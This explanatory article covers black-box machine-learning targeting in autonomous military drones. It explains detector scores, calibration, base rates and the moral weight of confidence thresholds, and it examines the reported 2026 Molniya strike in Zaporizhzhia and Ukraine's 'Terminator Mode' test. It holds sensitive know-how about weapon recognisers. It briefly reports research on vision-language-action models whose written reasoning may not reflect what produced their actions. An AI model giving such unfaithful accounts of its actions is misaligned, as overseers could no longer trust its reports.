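# Black-box algorithms in autonomous drones and the ethics of opaque decisions in war

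## What makes a drone's decision system a black box?

Many military drones need a remote operator to steer them and fire their weapons, but some now carry software that recognises objects in camera images and can select targets. Engineers make much of this software by machine learning. They have a computer adjust a very large set of numbers until its answers fit a collection of example pictures, rather than writing down what a tank looks like. The resulting software can perform well even when neither its makers nor the soldiers who use it can fully explain why it marked one vehicle and not another. Such a system is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

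Not every armed drone is an autonomous weapon, and not every autonomous weapon uses artificial intelligence (AI), as Anews, a Turkish news site, pointed out in November 2026 when it reported on the weapons talks in Geneva. Public argument about these weapons often misses both distinctions.

### Who picks the target

With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the camera feed, chooses a target and fires. Software may keep the aircraft level or hold it over a spot, but it has no part in the choice.

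On other drones, the operator still chooses the target by marking a vehicle on the screen, and software then follows it for the last stretch of the flight. Armies want this because jamming can cut the radio link shortly before the drone arrives. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the many systems called military AI, reports that Ukrainian firms regard such "last mile" autonomy as a critical answer to Russian jamming. One of them, TAF Drones, advertises a module that keeps a drone on its target after the link is lost, even if the target moves.

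The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls a weapon autonomous if it can pick out targets and attack them with no more human involvement once somebody has activated it. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it strikes when the measurements match a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing to attack. The person therefore does not know beforehand which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The United States Department of Defense applies the same test in its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. It counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator watches and can override it, as long as the weapon needs no further input to select and attack targets. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only what an operator has selected.

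According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), people have so far supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time and been able to step in, and armies generally use these weapons only against military objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships.

The line between last-mile software and an autonomous weapon is less firm than the definitions suggest. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it locks on to a target that a person has already defined. Wood and colleagues class last-mile systems as the most constrained form of AI-enabled autonomous weapon, though they grant that many will often not be properly autonomous. Much depends on what the software does when it loses sight of the vehicle the operator marked. If it breaks off the attack, the operator has still made the choice, but if it can switch to the next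 similar-looking vehicle, the software has selected a target, however the manufacturer describes it. Outsiders can seldom tell from a video of the strike which kind of software was used.

A drone can fly autonomously without being an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. It may plot its own route, or even manoeuvre against another aircraft, and still leave every attack to a person. Computer tools that recommend targets to a human planner also fall outside the definition, although some of them are just as opaque.

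Some advocates of autonomous weapons say that the weapon "decides". The ICRC rejects this wording: a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and remains accountable for it. The point matters because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, lays its duties on people. Three of them recur throughout the dispute over opaque weapons:

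- Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the incidental harm that the attacker expects it to do to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.
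- Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an attack to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm to a minimum.

The user of an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements before switching it on, for every strike that may follow. The judgements can be only as good as the user's ability to foresee what the weapon will hit.

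### Written rules and learned ones

Autonomous weapons have existed for decades, and the older ones generally run on rules that a person wrote. Wood and colleagues give the example of the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on enemy radar signals. In outline, the rule for this type of weapon is that if the receiver picks up a signal of a listed kind, the weapon flies to its source. After a strike, an engineer could point to the rule and the signal that satisfied it.

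Nobody has managed to write such a sentence for "looks like a tank". Tanks appear from above and from the side, half under trees, muddy, burnt out or under snow. So developers turn to learned systems, and for pictures mostly to neural networks. The smallest working part of a neural network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the products and passes on a value that depends on the sum:

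output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, which are the brightness values of the picture's pixels in the first layer and the previous layer's outputs in later layers. The w's and the b are the parameters, and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. A network contains millions of parameters, sometimes billions.

Training sets the values of the parameters. People first label a large number of pictures. The computer runs a picture through the network, compares the output with the label, and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error. It then shifts every parameter a little in the better direction (in symbols, w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where E measures the error and η sets the size of the step) and repeats the process with other pictures many thousands of times. Nobody tells the network that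 tanks have tracks. If tracks help to reduce the error, some combination of parameters will come to respond to them. If most of the tanks in the examples stand on sand, the parameters may come to respond to sand in the same way.

Developers also choose the object classes, which are the labels the network can assign, such as tank, truck or car. The network gives each object it detects a score for each class, and the software treats the object as a match if a score passes a confidence threshold that people have set. In an autonomous weapon built this way, the target profile consists of certain classes and a threshold. If the list has no class for combine harvesters, the network cannot label one correctly. The harvester either scores low in every class or is matched to a wrong one.

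Makers like to advertise how much training data they used. Wood and colleagues quote a report on the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, whose algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images and can capture fixed targets in an emergency without the operator. They calculate that 800,000 frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and doubt whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside the vehicles it hits. The comparison is a little unfair, as they partly admit, because carefully chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames of a film. But the number of frames is not reassuring either, because it does not show which vehicles, seasons, angles and kinds of damage the images cover, which matters more.

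A weapon can be autonomous without any of this machinery. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and holds that autonomous weapons "may, but need not" rely on AI. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, offers reasons why older autonomous weapons have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns: they stay in one place, the user is nearby and can see what is changing around them, and their target profiles are simple. An autonomous drone does not stay in one place or near its user, and if it uses a learned recogniser, its target profile is no longer simple either.

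An AI system is not necessarily opaque. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which Unal and Richard (2024) wrote for the United Nations disarmament office, notes that states have never agreed on a definition of AI. People use the term broadly enough to include a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a person can read from top to bottom. A computer can learn a short tree from data, and a person can still read the result. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes separate rules for AI-powered autonomous weapons because existing treaties do not distinguish them from conventional ones. Wood and colleagues would rather drop the word "AI" from the debate as far as possible and name the particular system and its task. Their advice is more useful for discussing opacity, because a ten-question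 tree and a vision network with millions of parameters are both called AI but have little else in common.

### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* identifies three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how a learned system computes and how people reason. Scott Sullivan, a professor at the United States Military Academy, uses the same three categories in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) and expects military AI to suffer from all of them.

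A drone's decision system can be a black box because it is secret. The maker of an attack drone keeps its training images and its list of object classes from the public, and perhaps from the army that buys the drone. Sullivan thinks it is right for such information to stay classified. The engineers who made the drone may still understand it perfectly, and a radar-homing weapon that follows a one-sentence rule can be just as secret.

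Even when nothing about a system is secret, it can remain opaque to people who lack the skill to understand it. A drone operator's screen might show a box around a vehicle with the words "truck, 0.87". The number means that the software is right 87 times in 100 only if someone has checked its scores against real results and corrected them. An operator who doesn't know this may well read it that way regardless. Access to the program code would not clear up the mistake, but a few days of good instruction might.

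The mismatch is a different problem because experts face it too. If a drone marks a farm tractor as an armoured vehicle, an engineer with the drone, its code, every training picture and the value of every parameter can repeat the whole calculation and get the same score, but that does not explain the mistake. Sullivan names two obstacles to explaining it. A single output can involve millions of operations, more than anyone could follow, and the steps do not correspond to human concepts, so following them would not help much anyway. Burrell's example was a network that reads handwritten digits. A person would explain an 8 by its two loops, but the network does not break the task into loops, bars and diagonals. Similarly, the engineer will not find a parameter in the drone's system that means "gun barrel".

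Some computer scientists dislike the phrase "black box". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that anyone can look at all the numbers in one: "It's not a black box. It's a complex box", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Kroll goes further in *The fallacy of inscrutability*. He argues that people can always understand software through its design, purpose, inputs, outputs and outcomes, and that when a system is closed to them, usually someone with power has closed it.

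Kroll's argument is a good answer to officials who call a system unknowable when the real obstacle is a contract or classification, and it applies to much of what outsiders do not know about military drones. It is less useful for explaining the tractor. An investigator may know that the drone was designed to find armoured vehicles, and that it found them in most of its trials, without knowing why it went wrong on one afternoon over one field. Bengio concedes that working out what such a system has learned takes much more effort than looking at its numbers. "Black box" is therefore a fair name for the mismatch, provided it means that the inside is hard to understand, not that it is sealed.

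### Predictable and understandable

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that AI should do what people expect it to do, and for intelligible reasons. The first depends on predictability, which is how well people can foresee what a system will do in given conditions. The second depends on understandability, which is how well they can grasp why the system does it. A drone's decision system can have either quality without the other. In *Mystery Machines* (2020), the press release for the study, UNIDIR complained of "significant ambiguity" about what both words mean when people apply them to an intelligent system.

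The radar-homing weapon is understood but not predictable. Its engineers can state the rule it follows and explain afterwards why it struck, but the person who launches it cannot know which radar will be switched on, when, or who will be standing beside it. The landmine is the extreme case, because its mechanism is very simple but nobody can know in advance who its victim will be. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* states that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree because their environment triggers them. It adds that users can make the consequences more predictable, without learning more about the mechanism, by limiting the task, the area, the surroundings and the time for which the weapon is active.

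A system can be predictable without being understood. Suppose testers fly a drone with a learned recogniser a thousand times over the same stretch of desert, in daylight, past one type of tank, and it finds the tank 970 times. The testers can now forecast the next hundred flights rather well, at about 97 finds and three misses. But they cannot say which three flights will miss or what the recogniser responds to, which could be the turret, the shadow or the contrast with the sand. This gap in their knowledge may matter little as long as the drone stays over that desert, and people dispute whether users need an explanation at all in such a case.

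The gap begins to matter when conditions change, which engineers call distribution shift. Suppose the army moves the drone to a region of snow and farmland. If the testers knew that the drone recognized targets by the turret, they would have some reason to expect it to work there too. If they knew that it relied on contrast with the sand, they would ground it. Because they don't know which cue it uses, they can only repeat the trials in the new region, and again when the snow melts.

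## How does a learned system go from camera image to strike?

In outline, a drone that selects its own targets goes from picture to attack in five steps. The camera takes a picture, a neural network scores the objects in it, a threshold turns some of the scores into matches, a tracker links the matches from one picture to the next, and software steers the drone and starts the attack. If the network labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle, the mistake does harm only when other software acts on the label. People wrote most of this chain and can read it, but they cannot read the neural network, and every later step relies on its output.

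### From pixels to an attack

People choose the camera and usually the drone's altitude, and these choices determine whether a truck covers a thousand pixels in the image or thirty.

The network that scores the picture is generally an object detector. As Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues explain in *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a detector puts boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box scores for the classes on a fixed list. People write that list and label the training pictures. Training produces only the parameters, or weights, which are the part of the chain that people cannot read.

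The threshold is a single number, which a person can read or change in seconds.

A single video frame is a poor basis for an attack, so a tracker follows each box across successive frames. It predicts where the box will appear next from the object's past movement, and treats a matching box near that position as the same object. People choose how many frames must match before the drone acts and how long the tracker may continue after losing the object. Some trackers also use a second neural network to compare the object's appearance between frames, which makes part of this step opaque too.

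A long run of matches is weaker evidence than it seems because the frames are not independent. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of farm tractors. If five frames were independent tests, the chance of five errors in a row would be 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. But the frames show the same tractor from almost the same angle, in the same light, within a second, so whatever caused the error in the first frame will probably cause it in the other four. Tracking therefore filters out errors that last only a frame or two, but does little about persistent ones.

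In the simplest design, the drone follows a written rule for when to attack. It attacks if the software assigns the object to a listed class, the score has stayed above the threshold for a set number of frames, the object is inside the area the user marked, and the time limit has not run out. After a strike on a tractor, an investigator could check each condition in the log: armoured vehicle, 0.91, twelve frames, inside the area, fourteen minutes left. The investigator could confirm that the software followed its rule, but could not tell from the log why the tractor scored 0.91 as an armoured vehicle.

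### What a score is

The last layer of the network produces a raw score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. Many networks turn the raw scores into shares of 1 with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, pᵢ is the resulting share, n is the number of classes, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If a detector has three classes, tank, truck and car, and gives an object the raw scores 2, 1 and 0, the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives about 0.67 for tank, 0.24 for truck and 0.09 for car.

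These numbers look like probabilities, but the formula does not check them against how often the system is right. If training had made every raw score twice as large, at 4, 2 and 0, the classes would rank in the same order, but the score for tank would be 0.87. The score depends only on how far one raw score is above the others, and it does not show why the system favored that class.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between the raw scores. A combine harvester that fits all three classes badly, with raw scores of −6, −7 and −8, gets shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as well. Because the shares have to add up to 1, an object that belongs to none of the classes still gets a best class. Many detectors address this with an extra class for background, and others score each class separately so that all the scores can be low. Either remedy works only if the network gives harvesters low scores,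 and its training data may not have included any harvesters.

Montoya and colleagues showed several detectors, trained on everyday objects or on driving scenes, pictures of objects outside their list of known classes. A detector trained on driving scenes returned no box for 59% of the pictures in one set. The detectors found unknown objects that resembled a known class, as a zebra resembles a horse, more often than stranger ones, but they were also more likely to confuse the lookalikes with that class.

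This pattern is a problem in a weapon. Ignoring a playground slide harms nobody, but the civilian objects at most risk are those that look rather like military ones, such as harvesters, diggers and lorries carrying pipes. For these, a high score is weak evidence that they are military. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), a paper on recognising unfamiliar objects, makes the general point that high confidence in a known class does not imply enough evidence to accept it.

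### When 0.8 does not mean 80%

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated. Developers check this by running it on labelled pictures and measuring what share of the boxes that scored around 0.8 are correct.

Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, according to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026). *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that neural-network object detectors are also often poorly calibrated, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images.

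A simple correction for this overconfidence is to divide all the raw scores by one number, which developers choose so that the resulting confidence fits the results on labelled pictures. Dividing 4, 2 and 0 by two, for instance, lowers the confidence for "tank" from 0.87 to 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so the detector becomes no better at telling a tractor from a tank. The correction also suits the conditions in which developers took the labelled pictures, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a study of detectors in changed conditions, reports that calibration often fails in new ones.

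Calibration can't account for objects the detector misses because, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes, a missed object has no box and therefore no score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) adds that object detectors give no probability that a region is empty. A drone's software may put a box around a tank with a well-calibrated score of 0.95 and nothing around the ditch beside it. The 0.95 applies only to the tank. The software has not estimated the chance that people are in the ditch, and whoever judges proportionality needs that estimate.

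### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that does very well in tests can still be wrong about most of the objects it flags in use, if few of the objects it sees are targets. Statisticians call the proportion that are targets the base rate.

Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military. Its software finds 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags only 2% of the others. On average it will flag 9.5 real targets (95% of 10) and 19.8 civilian objects (2% of 990). The share of its flags that are right is

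9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) ≈ 0.32

or about a third. The 2% looks small, but it applies to a group 99 times as large.

If the same drone, with the same software, flew over an armoured column where 500 of the 1,000 objects were military, it would flag 475 of them and 10 civilian objects, so 98% of its flags would be right. An army that tested the drone against the column would find its flags much less reliable over a market town, or over the same ground after the tanks withdrew and families drove back to their farms. Scores that were accurate for the column would also be much too high for the town.

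The civilian study *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors on 3,592 pictures taken from drones, aircraft and satellites, with 80 classes of object. The best detector made 21,408 correct detections and 47,058 wrong ones, so 31% of its detections were right. That is close to the result in the worked example, but part of the reason is different. These detectors had learned from photographs taken at ground level, with no further training on aerial views. A detector built for aerial pictures should do better.

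Tsourveloudis gives this result as a "69% false positive rate", meaning the share of flags that are wrong. Many engineers use the same phrase for the share of harmless objects that a system flags. In the worked example, 68% of flags are wrong, while 2% of harmless objects are flagged. A seller could accurately quote either figure, so a buyer should ask whether the rate is a share of flags or of harmless objects.

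### The threshold as a moral choice

Raising the threshold removes some of the wrongful flags, but it removes some of the correct ones too. Suppose that at a high threshold the drone finds 70% of the military objects and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others, and that at a low threshold the figures are 99% and 10%. These numbers are invented, but every detector that makes mistakes has a trade-off of this kind. For the 1,000 objects of the example they give:

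| Threshold | Military objects found (of 10) | Military objects missed | Civilian objects wrongly flagged (of 990) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 3 | about 2 | 78% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 0.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99 | 9% |

If the drone attacks whatever it flags, the step from the middle row to the high one spares about 18 civilian objects and lets two or three more targets escape. Mathematics cannot say whether that is a good exchange. It can only show what a given threshold implies. Let W stand for how bad a wrongful attack is and M for how bad it is to miss a real target, and suppose for the moment that the score p really is the chance that the object is military. Attacking risks a wrongful attack with probability 1 − p, and holding back risks a miss with probability p. Attacking has the lower expected cost only when (1 − p)W is less than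 pM, which means when

p > W / (W + M)

A threshold of 0.5 treats a wrongful attack and a missed target as equally bad. At 0.9, a wrongful attack counts nine times as much as a missed target, and at 0.99 it counts 99 times as much.

Developers often choose the threshold for other reasons. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* reports that common evaluations fix it at values such as 0.3 or 0.5, and Montoya and colleagues say the usual practice is to choose the value that gives the best accuracy on a set of test pictures. This is harmless in software that counts cars, but in a weapon that attacked on its own, a threshold of 0.3 would mean that missing a target was more than twice as bad as attacking something civilian. Hardly anyone would openly defend that judgment, but an engineer could unknowingly adopt it by leaving a default value in place.

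Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that armies acting in good faith will set their systems to minimize wrongful flags and accept more misses. He cites the rule of humanitarian law that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. This is a reasonable account of what such armies ought to do, but it is an assumption, not a finding about how any army sets its weapons. A tank that the drone misses may go on to shell a village or overrun a trench, and the commander of the soldiers in that trench can make a serious case for a lower threshold for flagging targets. Wood's position is still stronger, at least for most attacks, because an army can often attack a missed target later or with another weapon, but it cannot undo a strike on a family car.

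Someone has to choose the threshold before the flight, and it then applies to every object the drone meets. A soldier with a rifle can see each person and weighs the doubt about them separately, whereas the engineer who sets the threshold may be months and hundreds of kilometres away. With the same setting, 98% of the flags are right over the armoured column, but two thirds are wrong over the town, and the errors may affect some people more than others. A user could raise the threshold before flying over the town, but only if the maker allows it and the user knows roughly how rare targets are there.

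The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what happens after the system flags an object. Tsourveloudis thinks a detector with many false alarms may be acceptable where an operator can filter them out, particularly in search and rescue, where overlooking a survivor is the worse mistake, but he rules out the same detector for fully autonomous use. An army that moves a recogniser from a system in which people check every flag to one that attacks without human approval should not keep the same detection threshold.

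### Flying by trial and reward

In the steps described so far, only the scoring of the picture had to be learned. In recent research, developers have also trained networks to fly the drone, mostly by reinforcement learning. A simulated drone tries out movements and earns points for results the developers want, and a computer adjusts the network to make the movements that earned points more likely. The resulting network, called a policy, then flies a real drone.

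Drone racing shows how well a learned controller can work. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, at speeds of up to 100 km/h. Its policy, which Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues describe in *MonoRace* (2026), is a neural network that sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The network is tiny by current standards, with three layers of 64 units, but it still has more than 8,000 weights between those layers, and no one can explain a turn by reading them.

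Engineers can read the reward because people wrote it, but reading it does not tell them which habits the drone has learned in earning it. In Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues' *SkyDreamer* (2025), another racing system from Delft, the reward adds points for progress along the track and for passing a gate, and subtracts some for rotating too fast. It contains nothing about keeping the gates in the camera's view, yet the drone learned to do that anyway, and in this case the unplanned habit was useful.

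A policy is also limited by its simulator, because it learns to handle only the problems the simulator includes. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulations predicted real lap times closely but real crashes less well, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images.

Some policies also change their behaviour during a flight. *RAPTOR* (2025) presents a single network that can steer drones it was never trained on, by adjusting within moments to how each one responds. The paper reports flights on ten different quadrotors. This adaptability is useful for an army with damaged or improvised aircraft. But the drone's next movement then depends on what happened earlier in the flight as well as on the weights and current sensor readings, so an investigator would also need a record of what the drone had been doing before.

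Verraest and colleagues write that most earlier policies that fly from images "largely operate as black boxes". Their network partly addresses this by also producing readable estimates of the drone's position, speed and other properties. After a crash, an engineer can check whether the estimated position was wrong, but a correct estimate would not explain why the drone banked left.

If a racing policy flew an armed drone that had a separate target-recognition system, the policy would affect how the drone reached a target, not which target it attacked. Engineers could also constrain the policy with hand-written rules, such as one that turns the drone back at the edge of the permitted area regardless of the network's commands. The opacity becomes more serious when a single network both recognises targets and flies the drone.

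### Drones that take instructions in words

The first step in that direction is to replace the list of classes with ordinary language. An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever its user types, because it has learned to match pictures with text. On an armed drone, the target profile could then be a phrase, which is easier for a commander to read than a list of classes but is a poorer guide to what the software will do. In *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of detectors for plants, the same object could score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another. When Tsourveloudis gave one detector all 80 class names at once, it found only 218 of the 86,558 objects in his pictures. When he gave it only the names of things that were in each picture, and put "Aerial view of" before each name, it found 2,014 and made just 160 wrong detections, but it still missed nearly all the objects.

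*Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes models that start from a network trained on pictures and text from the internet. Such a model takes in a camera image and an instruction such as "fly to the red building", and outputs a short series of movements. The drone carries these out, the camera supplies a new image, and the model produces the next series. The route results from these repeated predictions, and no part of the software plans it as a whole. *VLA-AN* (2025) describes a model of this kind that runs on board a drone.

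These are civilian systems, but a drone that attacked in this way would lack most of what people can read in the five-step chain. It would not need a box around the chosen object, a class score or a threshold. Like any system that makes mistakes, it would still trade missed targets against wrongful attacks, but that balance would result from training, without anyone having chosen it. A commander who found the drone too aggressive would have no threshold to raise.

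Engineers have not settled on using models that go straight from image to movement. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey written largely by staff of the drone maker Autel Robotics, compares this design with two others. Older drones used separate modules, which engineers could examine individually, but an early error could spread through the rest. Other drones use a language model to write a plan in words and simpler software to fly. People can read the plan, but it sometimes contains fabricated information. Models that go straight from image to movement are flexible but unreliable on long tasks. In one set of tests, 33.2% of flights reached their goal in familiar scenes, compared with 10.7% in new ones.

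A drone that writes out its plans in plain English is less opaque only if the reasons it gives are the real ones. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in self-driving cars. In the paper's terms, reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the movement. For example, if a model writes that it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road, and that reasoning is faithful, then removing the tree from the picture should make the car drive straight on.

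Researchers compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes, one from before and one from after a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded good driving. One person judged whether each version's written reasoning fitted the scene. The later version often chose a better path even where its reasoning had stayed the same or become worse, so the reasoning was a poor guide to the quality of the driving. One annotator and 200 scenes provide only limited evidence, but *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a similar gap in robots between the plan a model writes and the result of the robot's movements.

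Foutter and colleagues then trained a model to write text that agreed with the scene, with itself and with the movement that followed. In artificially altered scenes, it responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. They concede that perfectly consistent text does not prove that the movement came from it, because the model may compute the movement another way and add a plausible explanation. On a drone, a log that read "armoured vehicle, gun raised, moving towards the front" would persuade far more people than a score of 0.91 alone. To find out whether the log gave the real reason for an attack, engineers would have to change the text or the picture and see whether the drone still attacked.

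## What is known about drones that have chosen their own targets?

The best-documented case so far is a Russian strike that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from an investigation The New York Times published on 24 August and from other outlets' reports on that investigation.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing aircraft that Russian forces have flown at the front since May 2024. UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* describes a plywood fuselage and foam wings, with materials that cost less than $500. A person normally steers it using the view from its front camera.

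According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones had no radio link and transmitted no signals. One failed to clear an apartment building on its way in, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast fatally injured Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India (2026).

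Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a newspaper investigation in which Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators said that no human had picked the object the drone was meant to hit. They think that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that as it gets close, its software picks something there that it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank.

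Whether this makes the Molniya an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. The operators chose the petrol station. If the station was the target, the software chose only where to hit it, and the drone would probably fall outside the ICRC's definition. The phrase "final aim point" in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* fits this reading. But if the software was free to attack any propane tank it found near the end of its route, including one on a passing lorry, then the software selected the target. This second reading fits the reporting better. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, describes a drone that reaches an assigned area, searches its camera images for the kinds of object it knows, and attacks. Neither Rzeczpospolita nor Meduza gives the size of that area, and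 if it was no bigger than a forecourt, the two readings differ little.

### What the investigators could read

The recovered drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells to students, developers and startups for $249 and up. The computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could examine its terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that specified which classes of object the software had learned to attack.

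People wrote or supplied these parts of the system, and they explain a good deal. The images show how a drone without a radio link could find its way to a petrol station. The list of classes shows that a propane tank could be a target because somebody decided it should be one.

The images and code do not show why the software would choose one object over another on that approach. Rzeczpospolita reports that local authorities told the Times the targets in Russia's trials included fuel pumps as well as propane tanks, so a camera pointed at a forecourt might have had several possible targets in view. Which one scored highest would depend on the network's parameters, the angle and the light. The words "propane tank" on a list also do not show which features of a tank the network responds to. Meduza, Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times all mention the images and the code, but none mentions a record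 of the scores from the last seconds of the flight.

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute quoted by Rzeczpospolita, called the drone a preprogrammed tool that had been trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. If he is right, it is also uncertain how well the network could recognize real tanks after learning from simulated ones.

The people defending Zaporizhzhia know what the drones search for, but they also have to guess which visual cue the recognition software relies on. According to Tom's Hardware, they have put up about 240 miles of netting against drones and set plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. Tom's Hardware gives no evidence on whether the sheeting works.

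The Insider attributes the crash that caused the three deaths to the drone's failure to manoeuvre around the building. The drone hit the building before it reached its probable target, a propane tank, so its software may have recognised the tank correctly. The reported facts therefore do not support treating the deaths as a case of mistaken identity, and better recognition would not have helped the victims. The cause might have been the flight control, the planned route or the wind, and a Molniya with a pilot could have hit the same wall. If the drone had worked as its makers intended, it would have blown up a propane tank at a civilian petrol station, which might have killed more people.

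### How far the evidence goes

Rzeczpospolita points out that missing antennas would not by themselves prove that the drone chose its target, since an aircraft without a radio can follow a programmed route. The computer does not prove it either, because a drone might carry one just to compare terrain images with the ground below. The code is much stronger evidence because it includes a list of things to attack, which a drone that only follows a route would not need.

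But the only public evidence of what the code contains is the Ukrainian specialists' account. The reporters photographed modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs show Jetson Orin modules, but this is evidence only about the hardware. Accounts also differ on where the two drones came from. According to Meduza's summary, they took part in the attack, while according to Rzeczpospolita, they were used in earlier ones. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article, as Meduza notes, although Ukrainian officials said that its computer was also readable.

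Investigators also inferred that the drone was probably heading for the propane tanks, based on the classes on the list and where the operators had sent it. Nobody has published evidence that the software had selected any object before the drone reached the wall. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". That may be a fair description of the software's purpose, but nobody has shown that it happened in the last seconds of this flight.

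Minaiev and his colleagues belong to one side of the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. However, Ukrainian claims about an autonomous Molniya predate the deaths. On 3 July, DSnews.ua's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised Ukraine's defence minister, that Russia had begun to use an autonomous version in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia. He added that drone detectors would no longer save people, presumably because many of them rely on radio signals. Ukraine had also recovered similar wreckage before the strike, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. Russia was therefore probably flying Molniyas that could choose what to hit, but it is less certain that this one had chosen a target when it crashed.

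Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone choosing its own target and killing civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, she said this was true if the findings were correct. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe it was the first such case, and Gizmodo wrote only that it "could be" the first reported instance in this war. Bondar's claim is limited to Russian drones and civilian deaths, and a Ukrainian manufacturer says that his drones killed soldiers in this way two years earlier.

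### Ukraine's own tests

The manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, spoke to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the magazine's article to 10 June 2026. He said the test took place in 2024 and involved ten quadcopters in what he called "Terminator Mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The drones flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says this is, "if true", the most concrete confirmation yet of a killing without a human decision.

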